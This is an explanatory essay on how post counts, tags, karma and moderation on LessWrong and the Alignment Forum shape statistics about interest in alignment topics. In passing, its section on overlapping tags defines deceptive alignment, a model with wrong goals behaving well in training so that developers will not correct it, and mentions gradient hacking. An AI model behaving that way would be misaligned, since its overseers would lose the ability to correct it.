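# LessWrong and Alignment Forum statistics as a measure of interest in alignment topics

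## The two forums and what their statistics are used to show

AI alignment is the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act in line with human values. Much of the discussion about it takes place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Both sites publicly record each post's date, author, topic labels, votes and comments. People count these records to chart which alignment topics gained or lost attention over the years.

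LessWrong is a public forum on rationality, AI and related subjects. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in November 2006. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009, with his old blog posts as its first content. *LessWrong*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a decline that began around 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction and another regular, Scott Alexander, started posting most of his essays on his own blog. By 2015 activity had shrunk to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017, and activity recovered. Charts covering the site's whole history therefore have a trough in the mid-2010s. On this account, the trough has a lot to do with where a few prolific people chose to write, and doesn't show that they had lost interest in their subjects.

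The same team built the Alignment Forum, a selective forum for alignment research. According to a separate entry on the EA Forum, its beta version opened on 10 July 2018, it officially launched on 29 October 2018, and its predecessor was the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from around 2015. The team wrote in the launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that a forum could make peer review much faster. They gave direct posting rights to some 50 to 100 members, mostly researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their collaborators.

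The two sites share one codebase and one database. Members' Alignment Forum posts appear automatically on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit directly to the Alignment Forum. Reviewers decide whether to accept each submission there, but it appears on LessWrong either way. Because non-members' work can reach the Alignment Forum in these ways, its contributors can outnumber its members. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of 2021 reports that several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, while the forum still had no more than about a hundred members.

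Every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post, so adding the two totals counts those posts twice. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by a member of the LessWrong team, describes the Alignment Forum as a place for especially good material with little noise, and explicitly rejects the idea that it should list all AI content. Its post count therefore reflects what a small membership wrote or picked out, while LessWrong's count includes posts of any quality from a much larger group.

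### One post and its record

On 14 December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI model predicts what security cameras will show and "knows" that someone has tampered with a camera, even though the footage looks fine. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering. ARC announced the report in a LessWrong post, and Longterm Wiki's *ARC's first technical report* preserves a copy of that post's page, dated 20 March 2026. The page's header contains nearly all the data that analysts of the forums use.

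The date, 14 December 2021, is the day the post went up. It can be much later than the work that the post describes. The authors are the user accounts that the post credits, here those of Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. (Many accounts on the site are pseudonyms, so an account is not always a name.)

The post has three topic labels, called tags: "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", "Alignment Research Center (ARC)" and "AI". "AI" is a core tag, one of the few broad tags that moderators try to apply to every post.

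The number 230 at the top is the post's karma, the sum of readers' weighted votes on it. A user's own karma comes from votes on what they wrote. The comment count, 90, includes replies. The post is also on the Alignment Forum, the smaller site, so the page links to that copy and shows the post's separate Alignment Forum karma, 95, next to the Greek letter omega.

The site lists the post's reading time as one minute because the post is only a short introduction with a link to the report in a Google document. Measuring activity by words written would therefore miss nearly all of the report. The karma score is from a single day, and an older LessWrong listing shows the same post with 225 points and the same 90 comments.

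A tag count is the number of posts that carry a tag, either in total or within a period. ARC's post carries several tags, so it also adds one to several counts. In August 2026, LessWrong's tag index listed 128 posts under "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" and 20,017 under "AI", with ARC's post in both. It also listed 216 under "Corrigibility" (whether an AI system lets people correct it) and 1,493 under "Interpretability" (the study of what goes on inside a model). Because the tags overlap, adding up the counts for several alignment topics does not give the number of alignment posts.

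### From counts to attention

When people write more posts on a topic, and vote and comment more on them, analysts want to infer that the topic is getting more attention. For example, the 2022 post on AI content counted posts per core tag per month and found that in 2021 no core tag had covered more than 30% of LessWrong posts. From April 2022, the number of AI posts rose sharply while most other tags held steady. The author took this to mean that "AI is what lots of people are currently thinking about on LessWrong".

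That may well be right, but attention here means the writing, reading, voting and commenting that a topic receives, and these can move in different directions. In the comments under the same post, one reader reported that there was now so much AI content that they read almost none of it and came to the site less often. Another had hidden the AI tag from their front page because the subject caused them severe anxiety. Outsiders also can't see how much people read. *lesswrong 260509*, a public dataset that someone collected from LessWrong in May 2026, includes a score, a vote count and the comments, but no number of views, so votes and comments have to stand in for reading, even by people who did neither.

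A post's score on LessWrong reflects how much attention and enjoyment it gave readers, so a ranking by score is not a ranking of contributions to knowledge. Among posts from 2025, an April Fools' post announcing that effective altruism had acquired the site has 364 points, two more than a long essay arguing that alignment remains a hard and unsolved problem. A post about eating bear fat with honey and salt flakes has 324 points, the same as a 26-minute essay titled "The Problem".

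A post count also doesn't measure how many researchers work on a topic. Before the Alignment Forum launched, its makers asked the people they had invited to the beta how much they expected to contribute. The 34 who answered predicted a combined total of about one post and three comments a day, or less than one post per person per month. At rates like these, a few people can change the total substantially by stopping or by starting to post daily, even if the field stays the same size. Posts on LessWrong as a whole also come disproportionately from a few writers. In the May 2026 dataset, 6,581 accounts have posted, but five of the most prolific authors account for 4,401 of the 45,933 posts, nearly a tenth.

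Money is a third quantity, and its relation to attention is less clear. After publishing its report, ARC announced prizes for proposed solutions on 3 January 2022 and posted the results on 9 March. LessWrong's tag page for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists 24 posts from the first three months of 2022, some of them contest entries, and 7 from the same months of 2023. The contest very likely led some people to write about the problem who otherwise might not have. The later fall in posts can't be used to estimate what ARC or anyone else was spending on the problem by then, because a laboratory that put fifty engineers on it and published one post would add only one to the count.

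### The chain from post to statistic

Interest in a topic shows up in forum statistics only after someone writes a post, the forum admits it, someone tags it, readers vote and comment, and an analyst counts the results. Any of these steps can change while interest stays the same, so the count for a tag could double in a year without twice as many people taking up the topic.

People may start or stop writing on the forum for reasons unrelated to the topic. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon described spending twenty minutes asking chatbots where to publish a certain kind of writing, and every one included LessWrong in its suggestions. This was one person's quick check and doesn't show how many people followed such advice, but it suggests that submissions could rise without any new interest if chatbots direct people to LessWrong with work they would have written anyway.

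The forums' admission rules have changed over time. The Alignment Forum opened a review queue for outsiders in August 2021, and LessWrong posted a policy on text written by language models on 24 March 2025. A jump or dip in the statistics near such a date may come from the new rule rather than a change in interest.

Tags can be added to a post long after it is published. LessWrong keeps a log for each tag, such as *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* (an interpretability method), that records who applied the tag to which post and when. If a volunteer labels a batch of old posts, the topic's count rises for the years when those posts were published. Charts made before and after the labelling would then show different counts for the same years, even though neither analyst made a mistake.

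Votes and comments depend on who is around to give them. An old post may have a low score because people got nothing out of it, or because there were fewer people to vote. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, an analysis of the EA Forum, starts from this problem and compares each post's karma with how active the forum was at the time. The same problem applies to any comparison of LessWrong posts from 2015 with posts from 2025.

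The statistics also depend on the analyst's choices, which readers of a finished chart rarely see. The May 2026 dataset excludes "shortform", the brief informal notes that some users prefer to full posts, but includes 2,095 event announcements. Its earliest post is dated 1 January 2005, four years before LessWrong existed and almost two before Overcoming Bias did, so a chart of posts per year would begin before the forum did unless the analyst chose a later start date. The analyst also has to choose between the mean and the median. The mean number of comments per post is 19.7 and the median is 4, because a few very long threads (the longest has 2,001 comments) raise the mean, and more than a quarter of the posts have no comments.

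### Getting the data

Someone who wants only a rough idea can read the numbers off the site. Each tag page lists the posts with that tag, along with their dates, points and comments, and the index of tags gives the total for each. Archive pages list posts by day or year. GreaterWrong, a separate website that mirrors LessWrong, has versions of these pages that are easy to copy from, and some of them show the number of votes as well as the score. For instance, one LessWrong archive page lists Christiano's post "Low-stakes alignment", from 30 April 2021, with 89 points from 35 votes. That is about two and a half points per vote, so a post's karma is not a count of the people who voted for it.

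For anything larger, people usually query the site's public programming interface. It uses GraphQL, a query language that returns only the fields the user requests. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* shows beginners how to open the site's query editor, choose between posts and comments, and look up the filters available for each. The EA Forum has the same kind of editor, which makes it fairly easy to compare the two communities.

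LessWrong's documentation from September 2026 describes a newer set of web addresses, intended mainly for AI agents, that return posts, comments, tags and user pages as plain text or structured data. Lists are limited to 100 items per request, so these addresses are better suited to looking up particular posts than to counting twenty thousand. The LessWrong code is open source, so an analyst who is unsure what a field means can read how the software computes it.

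Researchers can avoid collecting the data themselves by using a released dataset such as *lesswrong 260509*, which holds posts and 906,338 comments gathered through the GraphQL interface between 6 and 9 May 2026. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the dataset's description, so it would be sensible to recompute the summary figures in it before relying on them. The dataset contains only what an anonymous visitor could see, so posts that moderators rejected are missing. Scores are recorded as they stood on the day of collection. There is no field for tags, so counting posts by topic requires either fetching the tags from the site and matching them to the posts by identifier, or working out the topics from the text.

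## How tags are attached to posts and what they miss

LessWrong's tags come from authors, readers, moderators and, since 2023, a language model. The site's team introduced them to help people find old posts on a subject, and some rules that work well for that purpose make tag counts less accurate as a measure of interest.

### Creating, applying and removing a tag

Any registered user can create a tag. The team's rule of thumb is that a tag should have at least three good posts, preferably by two or more authors. The team reviews new tags and may rename, merge or delete them. It advises against tags for subjects of only temporary interest and against tags that would fit hundreds of posts, because lists that long don't help readers find posts. An idea that appears in many of the site's posts may therefore have no tag.

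Users can apply an existing tag to any post, whether or not they wrote it. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it fits the post, and other users can then vote for or against it. The sum of these votes is the tag relevance. It is separate from the post's karma, but users with more karma have stronger votes in both systems. A post keeps a tag as long as the tag's relevance is above zero.

Suppose a user whose vote is worth 2 points applies the "Corrigibility" tag to a post, giving the tag a relevance of 2. A 1-point vote against the tag would lower its relevance to 1 and leave it in place, while a 2-point vote would lower it to 0 and remove the tag. Every post on which the tag's relevance is above zero adds equally to the tag count, whether the relevance is 1 or 40. The team can also overrule the votes, for instance when it splits one tag into two.

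The team tells taggers not to aim for completeness. Posts that only touch on a subject may not need its tag, and the same goes for low-quality posts that technically discusses it. Event announcements should almost never have tags. This is good advice for building a list of worthwhile reading on corrigibility, but taggers who follow it will leave out some posts that an analyst would want to count, and weak posts more often than strong ones.

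On the EA Forum, a reply in *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have?* gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to apply tags liberally and let relevance votes push marginal posts down the list. Authors there don't always tag their posts, and one user posted a request titled *Please tag your posts*. If tagging habits differ between the two forums, the same tag could cover a larger share of the relevant posts on one than on the other, so a difference in tag counts may not reflect a difference in interest.

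### The campaign to tag old posts

The relaunched LessWrong had no topic tags until March 2020. By the middle of that month, half of all new posts were about Covid-19, and the team rushed out a single tag so that readers could filter them. Ruby (2020), in *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, announced the general system for the team in April. Anyone could apply tags, but only moderators could create them. According to LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page, the team opened tag creation to everyone on 9 July. Nearly every tag on a post from before March 2020 was therefore added retrospectively, in some cases more than ten years after the post was written.

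On 28 July, Ruby (2020) asked for volunteers to tag the whole archive in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*. Volunteers could look for posts that fit a chosen tag, or for tags that fit an untagged post. The team gave them spreadsheets of high-karma posts and of the most viewed posts. A progress bar on the front page tracked the tagging of the 4,735 posts with at least 25 karma, and on 22 August the team announced that it was full.

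The 25-karma threshold covered old posts less well than new ones. An upvote on the old site was worth 1 point. By 2020 an ordinary upvote from most long-standing users was worth 2, and strong votes brought the average to 3 or 4. The team had not recalculated the old scores, and one member estimated in the comments that 25 points in the early years were roughly equivalent to 50 in 2020. By that estimate, a 2010 post about as well liked as a 40-point post from 2020 would have had only 20 points and fallen below the threshold.

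The bar also counted a post as done once it had any tag, so a full bar didn't mean that each post had all the tags that fit it. The same team member noted that it was relatively easy to give every remaining post at least a core tag. A post about AI systems that deceive their developers could count as done with only the "AI" tag. One volunteer worried that if they missed some of a post's tags, the site would still mark it as tagged, and probably nobody would add the others.

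Retrospective tagging makes it hard to interpret growth in a tag's total. According to Ruby's call, LessWrong had accumulated 81 posts on anthropics, which is reasoning about what one can infer from one's own existence as an observer. In August 2026 the "Anthropics" tag had 309 posts. Many of the additional 228 must be new, but others may be old posts that people tagged later, and the two totals don't show how many are of each kind.

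### What the language model tags

In January 2023 the LessWrong team announced that a language model had started applying the core tags to new posts. Until then, a new post could go many hours without its tags, so readers who had hidden AI posts would still see some of them. The model's tags are credited to an account called TagWrong. The team was impressed by the model's accuracy but did not publish an error rate.

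The model handled six tags: Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community. The team was open to adding more but had little training data, because people had not reliably applied most other tags to older posts. When a post lacked a tag, the team had no good way to tell whether someone had rejected the tag or no one had considered it. A commenter under *[Site Meta] Feature Update* had already said in 2020 that a missing tag on an old post mostly meant that no one had thought about it yet. An analyst who counts posts without a tag as off-topic will therefore often include posts that no one checked for that topic.

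The tag logs partly show how people and software divided the work after that. In a 2024 copy of the log on LessWrong's *AI* page, TagWrong applied the tag in four of the seven most recent entries and ordinary users in the other three. On the *Outer Alignment* page (outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want), ordinary users made all seven of the latest entries in a copy from late 2024. The log for *Aligned AI Proposals* shows the same pattern.

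These samples are small, but they fit the 2023 announcement: the model helped with the broad tags, while the narrow alignment tags still depended on people choosing to apply them. The team may have expanded TagWrong's role since then. Anyone who wants to chart a particular tag can check whether TagWrong appears in its current log.

A second automated account, Review Bot, applies LessWrong's *Annual Review Market* tag. The tag relates to the site's yearly review of its best posts and doesn't describe a post's subject. Review Bot has applied it to an essay on testing language models, an announcement of a new site feature and a dispute about an organisation called Nonlinear. An analyst searching for the fastest-growing tags would need to remove tags like this one by hand.

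### Recall and wrongly tagged posts

Tagging recall is the fraction of posts on a topic that actually carry its tag. A tag count depends on recall, on the number of posts about the topic, and on the number of posts that carry the tag but shouldn't:

observed count = (relevant posts × recall) + wrongly tagged posts

Suppose that people write 100 posts about a topic in each of two years. Taggers catch 80% of them in the first year and 50% in the second, and nobody applies the tag wrongly. The counts are 80 and 50, so a chart shows a fall of 37.5% even though people wrote just as much about the topic as before. The errors can also cancel out, as in the last two rows of this table:

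| | Relevant posts | Recall | Wrongly tagged | Observed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80% | 0 | 80 |
| Second year | 100 | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Second year, if people write more | 160 | 50% | 0 | 80 |
| Second year, if people tag carelessly | 100 | 50% | 30 | 80 |

In the third row people wrote 60% more about the topic, and the count is the same as in the first year.

Tag counts can show a trend accurately despite low recall, as long as recall stays constant. If taggers catch half of the relevant posts every year and make no false matches, a doubling of posts still doubles the count. But there are good reasons to think that recall on LessWrong changes over time. The 2020 campaign concentrated on posts with high karma, which probably left many minor posts from the early years without specific tags. This would make a topic's early count too low and its later growth look too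 steep. Very recent posts may also be undercounted because people are still adding narrow tags to them, and the last few months of a chart can dip for that reason alone.

Posts get the wrong tags for several reasons. Many people choose a tag by its name without reading its description, and the team warns that this can make the tag drift from its intended meaning. In 2020 a contributor to a discussion of tags complained that people applied "Biology" to any post involving a living system, even if no biologist would want to read it. People can also tag posts from a list without opening them, so a misleading title can lead to a wrong tag.

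Authors also have a reason to add many tags, since each one lists the post on another page where readers may find it. In 2020, one user asked how many tags were appropriate, having noticed that adding many looked like an easy way to get more readers. The log for the "Outer Alignment" tag contains posts titled "Will AI and Humanity Go to War?" and "Claude seems to be smarter than LessWrong community". Either post may well discuss outer alignment, but an analyst would have to read them to find out.

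Sometimes a tag's count jumps because taggers agree on a new convention. In 2020, only the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long serial novel by Yudkowsky, had the "Fiction" tag, while every chapter of another serial had it. After some discussion, a volunteer tagged all the chapters of both serials and of a third work. The tags were all correct, but the "Fiction" count rose by a novel's worth of chapters without anyone writing new fiction.

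### Duplicate and overlapping tags

Some subjects have more than one tag. In LessWrong's tag index of 22 August 2026, "AI arms race" has 17 posts and "AI Racing" has 10. "Information theory" has 91 posts, and "Information Theory", with a capital T, has 159. Someone who looked up only "Information theory" would miss at least 68 posts.

When the EA Forum introduced tags, Gertler (2020) explained in *Forum update* that only moderators could create them for the time being, because otherwise the forum might end up with separate tags for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "AI risk". LessWrong now has all three, with 1,572 posts under "AI Risk", 99 under "AI Safety" and 8 under "AI Alignment".

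The "AI Alignment" tag is attached to only 8 posts and misses many of the alignment posts on LessWrong. About two thousand posts had come from the Alignment Forum alone by 2021. If those are about alignment, the tag's recall is at most 8 in 2,000, or 0.4%.

The number is so low because another tag already covered the subject. Ruby (2020), in *Core Tag Examples [temporary]*, shows that the core tag for the whole subject was called "AI Alignment" in April 2020. The team later renamed it "AI". In January 2022 someone who couldn't find an alignment tag asked *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?* One answer was that the "AI" tag was the alignment tag. Another was that no tag covered all of alignment and nothing else, though about 12 of the 15 posts with the highest relevance under "AI" were about alignment. The site also had no aliases to redirect people from one name to the other.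 Somebody later created a new "AI Alignment" tag.

The number of posts tagged "AI" isn't a count of alignment posts either, because the tag covers other topics too. The AI Alignment Forum's January 2025 description of the tag includes governance and transformative AI as well as alignment and safety, and LessWrong's guidance adds machine learning and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Because the tag was renamed, a 2020 chart labelled "AI Alignment" and a later one labelled "AI" may both show the same tag.

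Other tags have different meanings but apply to many of the same posts. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective it was trained for. Mesa-optimization occurs when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. In deceptive alignment, a model with the wrong goal behaves well in training so that its developers won't correct it. A post about how training could produce a deceptive model could reasonably carry any or all of these tags. In August 2026, "Inner Alignment" had 433 posts, "Mesa-Optimization" had 163 and "Deceptive Alignment" had 384.

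Those counts add up to 980, but the number of different posts could be from 433, if the largest tag contained everything in the other two, to 980, if no post had more than one of the tags. To get the actual number, an analyst has to download the three lists and count each post once. Duplicate tags such as "AI arms race" and "AI Racing", which together cover between 17 and 27 posts, should be counted the same way. If the analyst includes all the labels, counting each post once also protects against a false decline when taggers switch from one label to another.

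Broad tags do not automatically include the posts under narrower ones. In 2020 a user who wanted to add the alignment tag to "That Alien Message", a story by Yudkowsky, saw that it already had the tag for AI boxing, which means confining an AI so that it can't affect the outside world. The user asked whether that was enough and was told that the story should have both tags. The team was reluctant to build a formal hierarchy because most relationships between tags have exceptions, and people would have to undo the automatic labels. As a result, a count for a broad topic will miss any post that has only the narrower tag.

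Some of the clutter in the tag list disappears over time. In December 2025, LessWrong had a tag called *AI Safety, AI Alignment, Architecture, Conceptual Framework, Research Proposals*, apparently because someone had entered five topics as one tag. The August 2026 index no longer includes it. Deleting or merging tags improves the vocabulary but can also change the counts for past years, so an analyst should save a copy of the tag list with the data.

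### Tags that are newer than their topics

People often write about a subject for years before anyone creates a tag for it. In the edit history of LessWrong's tag portal, the page that sorts the main tags by theme, an editor who had just added 26 AI tags left a note about "Christmas wiki editing" and described them as important new tags from the past year. The editor also mentioned updating the page for the "AI" tag. That page's history shows a large edit by a user called plex on 25 December 2022, so the note very likely dates from then.

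One of the 26 was "Agent Foundations", the study of idealised reasoning and decision-making by agents, which had had its own forum since around 2015. Another was "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Researchers had published on that method in 2017. The list also included "Deceptive Alignment" and "Gradient Hacking" (a model manipulating its own training), both terms that date from 2019. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was newer. ARC had published its report in December 2021.

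A tag may have been created before it joined the portal, and a few of these tags may be older than the editor thought. Still, authors in 2019 could not have used "Deceptive Alignment", because LessWrong had no topic tags then. Their posts have it now only if someone added it later. If nobody searched thoroughly for such posts, a chart would show little interest in the topic in 2019 and a rise once the tag existed. A batch of old posts tagged around the same time in the tag's log suggests that someone searched the archive. If hardly any old posts were tagged, the early part of the chart is probably too low.

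The portal's editor also left out some tags, which the note lists as having "relatively few posts or low strategic importance". Among them were "AI Sentience", "Transformers" and "Aligned AI Proposals", which by August 2026 had 131, 80 and 178 posts respectively. "Sharp Left Turn" and "Encultured AI", which the editor included, had 30 and 4. Omitting tags was a sensible attempt to save space on a crowded page, but the team had told volunteers to start by getting to know the tags on the site's overview page, so the missing ones may have been easier to overlook.

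### Where relevance votes and core tags help

The tagging system has a way to correct mistakes, and its core tags are meant to cover the whole site. Each of these helps with a different use of the data.

Relevance votes are most useful for finding the main posts on a topic. Someone who reads the top twenty posts under "Corrigibility" has a good chance of seeing what users consider central, even if the tag is missing from half of the posts it fits. An analyst can also use the votes to remove doubtful posts, for example by counting only those with a relevance of at least 5. But a low score may just mean that only one person voted, so a higher cut-off would remove good matches along with bad ones. A volunteer in the 2020 campaign pointed out that ordering a tag's posts well takes votes from several people, and that few users were voting. Filtering by relevance also can't improve recall, because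 it can't add posts that never received the tag.

Core tags are better suited to measuring how much of LessWrong is about AI. The 2022 chart of AI's growing place on the site used them, and since 2023 the language model has made their coverage of new posts faster and probably more even. A fair number of posts probably still have no core tag, perhaps because many are event announcements. The six core tags and "Site Meta", which the index lists with them, had a combined 46,716 posts in August 2026, only slightly more than the 45,933 posts in the dataset from May of that year. If every post had a core tag, hardly any could have two, although the system allows it. Missing tags are unlikely to explain a change as large as the rise in AI posts in 2022, but they could matter for a shift of a few percentage points.

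To compare years on a narrow topic, an analyst needs to estimate recall in each one. The direct method is to read a random sample of posts from each year, decide which are about the topic, and see what fraction of those have the tag. The sample has to include untagged posts, because a sample of only tagged posts would show how many are false matches but not how many relevant posts the taggers missed.

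Estimating a tag's recall from a random sample of posts takes a lot of reading when the topic is rare. "Corrigibility" has 216 posts and "AI" has 20,017, so if all the corrigibility posts are also under "AI", a random thousand AI posts would contain about 11 of them. If an analyst reads enough to find 20 posts about corrigibility and 12 of them have the tag, the estimated recall is 60%, but the 95% margin of error with only 20 posts is about 21 percentage points either way. With samples that small, two years with estimates of 80% and 50% could have the same true recall. Searching the text for likely posts first would reduce the reading, but the search would also miss some.

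## What makes the number of posts rise or fall

Even if taggers labelled every post correctly, the number of posts on a topic would depend on more than people's interest in it. Contests and training programmes also prompt people to write, and moderators reject some of the resulting posts. The best-known rise in the forums' statistics, the jump in AI posts in 2022, coincided with several possible causes.

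### The jump of 2022

*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, a LessWrong team member's post from around the start of October 2022, excludes posts with karma below zero from its monthly counts. AI posts increased from April while most other core tags stayed level, so the new AI posts were in addition to the usual ones about rationality and other subjects.

The cutoff at zero removes posts that readers had voted down. A count that included them could rise just because many newcomers wrote bad posts about AI. The author also tried higher cutoffs, which made AI's share even larger, so weak posts don't explain the rise. Readers who had become preoccupied with AI would have been more inclined to vote for posts about it, so the larger share doesn't show that AI posts were better than the rest.

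The author offered several explanations, as impressions rather than findings. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", an essay that was extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances of solving alignment. A little later he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared around the same time as the first essay. Programmes that recruit and train alignment researchers, such as SERI MATS and Refine, were also starting to bring in people who worked on the problem full-time.

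Monthly totals can't separate these causes, because the first essay and both models came out in the same month. One cause may also have led to another. Someone could have read "Death With Dignity", joined a training programme because of it and written a first post there in the autumn. To learn more, an analyst would have to read the posts and count how many link to either essay, how many discuss the new models, how many came from people in a programme, and how many came from regulars who used to write about something else.

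Worried that AI was crowding out rationality, the site's original subject, the LessWrong team asked Duncan Sabien, a regular contributor, to turn the Center for Applied Rationality's handbook into a series of posts and publish it over a month. The "Rationality" count for that period therefore includes posts that the team commissioned. In January 2023 the team also began promoting rationality and world-modelling posts on the front page, which may have influenced what people chose to write.

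Later tag totals show that the jump lasted. By August 2026, the "AI" tag had 20,017 posts, a little over 40% of all posts since the site began. AI's share was at most 30% in 2021 and probably no higher in earlier years, so its average after 2021 must be well above 40%. Finding out whether the share is still growing would take a new count by month.

### Programmes and prizes

On LessWrong's tag index of August 2026, 372 posts have the tag "MATS Program" (formerly SERI MATS), a program in which people new to alignment research work under experienced mentors. AI Safety Camp, which forms teams for research projects, has 119 posts, and Refine has 34. Smaller tags include PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in researchers from other disciplines (32 posts), the AI Safety Mentors and Mentees Program (21), and CS 2881r, a Harvard course on AI safety (18).

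Programmes tend to produce posts in batches, because the members of a cohort start on a fixed date, work on projects for some weeks or months, and have results at about the same time. Even participants who aren't required to post have reasons to, since a forum post is a quick way to publish results and helps them become known before they look for jobs or grants. The tag totals don't distinguish required posts from voluntary ones, and they can also include announcements about the programme itself.

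The six tags together cover at most 596 posts, or about 3% of the AI total, which is far too few to explain the site's shift towards AI. The programmes probably contributed more than this count shows, because authors don't always add the tag and some people who enter the field through a programme keep posting for years afterwards.

A single cohort can greatly increase the number of posts on a narrow topic. The tag "Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)" had 211 posts in August 2026. If one mentor supervised ten people studying that method and each wrote two posts, the group would account for nearly a tenth of the tag's posts. Those posts would reflect what one mentor chose to supervise, and only indirectly how many people found the method promising.

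Prizes have deadlines, so their effect on a chart can be even more concentrated in time. The "Future Fund Worldview Prize" tag has 63 posts. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced the prize in September 2022. The prize was for arguments about when AI would match human abilities and how likely this was to end in catastrophe. FTX and the fund collapsed in November, so most entries probably date from that autumn. They make up only 0.3% of all AI posts, but they would make up a much larger share of a chart covering those few months, especially one about AI timelines or AI risk.

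A contest's tag may not list all of its entries. The tag "2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize" has only 6 posts, which seems very few for a multi-year contest. Some entries may have appeared on other sites, and others may lack the tag. ARC's prize for work on eliciting latent knowledge has no tag of its own in the index, so its entries are mixed with ordinary posts on the subject.

### Admission and moderation

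Posts by outsiders reach the Alignment Forum only through promotion or review. One user complained that the standards for promotion were unclear and that authors seemed to have no choice but to post and wait.

A topic's count on the Alignment Forum depends partly on which topics its members follow. Suppose two outsiders write equally good posts, one about interpretability and one about an idea that no member works on. The interpretability post has a better chance of promotion to the forum because more members will read it and feel able to judge it.

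Anyone can submit a post on LessWrong, but moderators check new users' first contributions before they go live. For a long time the moderators approved almost anything that was earnest or reasonably well written, and downvoted what they thought was bad. Around the beginning of April 2023, the LessWrong team announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that new users should expect heavier moderation. Many of the people arriving were interested in discussing AI but had little attachment to the site's standards of argument. Traffic had doubled in a year, according to figures a team member posted in the comments.

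Ruby explained the reasoning later that month in *LW moderation: my current thoughts and questions* (2023). The post grades contributions from Level 0 (spam) to Level 7 (work by the very top researchers). Until then, moderators had let in everything from Level 2 up. Ruby proposed a bar somewhere between Level 2.5 and Level 4. Level 3 means that a contribution doesn't seem very wrong or confused, and Level 4 means that it doesn't ask beginners' questions. The right bar depended on how many people were arriving, since the site could absorb some poor posts but not a large number. If ten times as many newcomers came, moderators might have to accept rejecting many good posts by mistake.

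This makes the counts harder to interpret, because for new users

published posts = submitted posts × fraction accepted

and the moderators may lower the fraction when submissions surge. Suppose that newcomers submit 100 posts about AI in one month and moderators accept 60% of them. A widely read article then brings the number to 200, and moderators respond by accepting only 30%. Sixty posts appear in each month, and a chart of newcomers' posts shows no change even though twice as many came in.

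Moderators also held AI posts to a higher standard than posts on most other subjects. In the comments on the announcement, a moderator said AI posts would get more scrutiny simply because there were so many of them. The moderator recommended about 16 hours of background reading and 4 hours of thinking to anyone whose AI post had fallen short. Moderators sent beginners to open threads for introductory questions, where their contributions would count as comments rather than posts. They also considered limiting new users to one post a week by default.

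Counts after April 2023 therefore probably understate how many beginners wanted to write about AI. This is a serious problem for measuring public interest in alignment. It matters less for tracking what established researchers are discussing, and the filter may even help with that.

The LessWrong team lists rejected posts and comments on a public moderation page, usually with a reason. The page has no totals, so the available figures are informal. While the team was building the page, one member estimated that moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day and that only two or three a day from newer users met the site's standard. By that estimate, moderators accepted a fifth to a quarter of newer users' comments. The acceptance rate for posts could be quite different.

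Some rejected posts can still be read at their own URLs. *Is intelligence a process rather than an entity*, for example, appears under a notice that it didn't meet the bar for new users, with "LLM-generated content" as the reason. Someone who collects posts by following links instead of using the site's own lists could count such posts by mistake.

### Text from language models

Language models make posts much less work to write, so submissions can rise without more people thinking about a topic. In its March 2025 policy, LessWrong told authors who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. They also had to vouch for everything in the text and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Authors could put AI text that didn't meet these standards in a labelled section that readers had to click to open. The team later added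 that first-time writers could not use any AI text.

In a revised policy, online by 18 March 2026, LessWrong acknowledged that the rule about style had in practice been a ban, which moderators had enforced fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones. A drop in posts just after March 2025 would therefore be easier to attribute to the earlier policy if it occurred mainly among new users.

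The 2026 version requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited into a marked block that names the model. Light editing is exempt, and so is research that an author did with a model's help but wrote up without it. A detection program checks the text outside the blocks. Before the revision, it automatically rejected posts that scored above a threshold only if they came from new users. The team extended automatic rejection to established users and announced that it would lower the threshold, so the revision could reduce the number of posts from long-time authors.

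Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that he had written several popular posts with substantial help from a model. He said that if he had been required to label them as AI-written, he would have either broken the rule or published them on a personal blog and perhaps shared a link. Moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detector had scored them zero. Other authors may move their essays to a personal blog without asking the moderators, which would lower the count even if those authors were still just as interested in the subject.

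Software seems to make the vast majority of rejections for AI writing. In early 2026 a user searched the moderation page and found about 12 posts in six months that moderators had rejected by hand for this reason. The same user put the number of accepted posts in February at 507. Some may contain AI text that nobody recognised. In a discussion of the 2025 policy, a moderator was confident that many new submissions were AI-generated and said they had become a lot harder to tell from human writing within a month or two.

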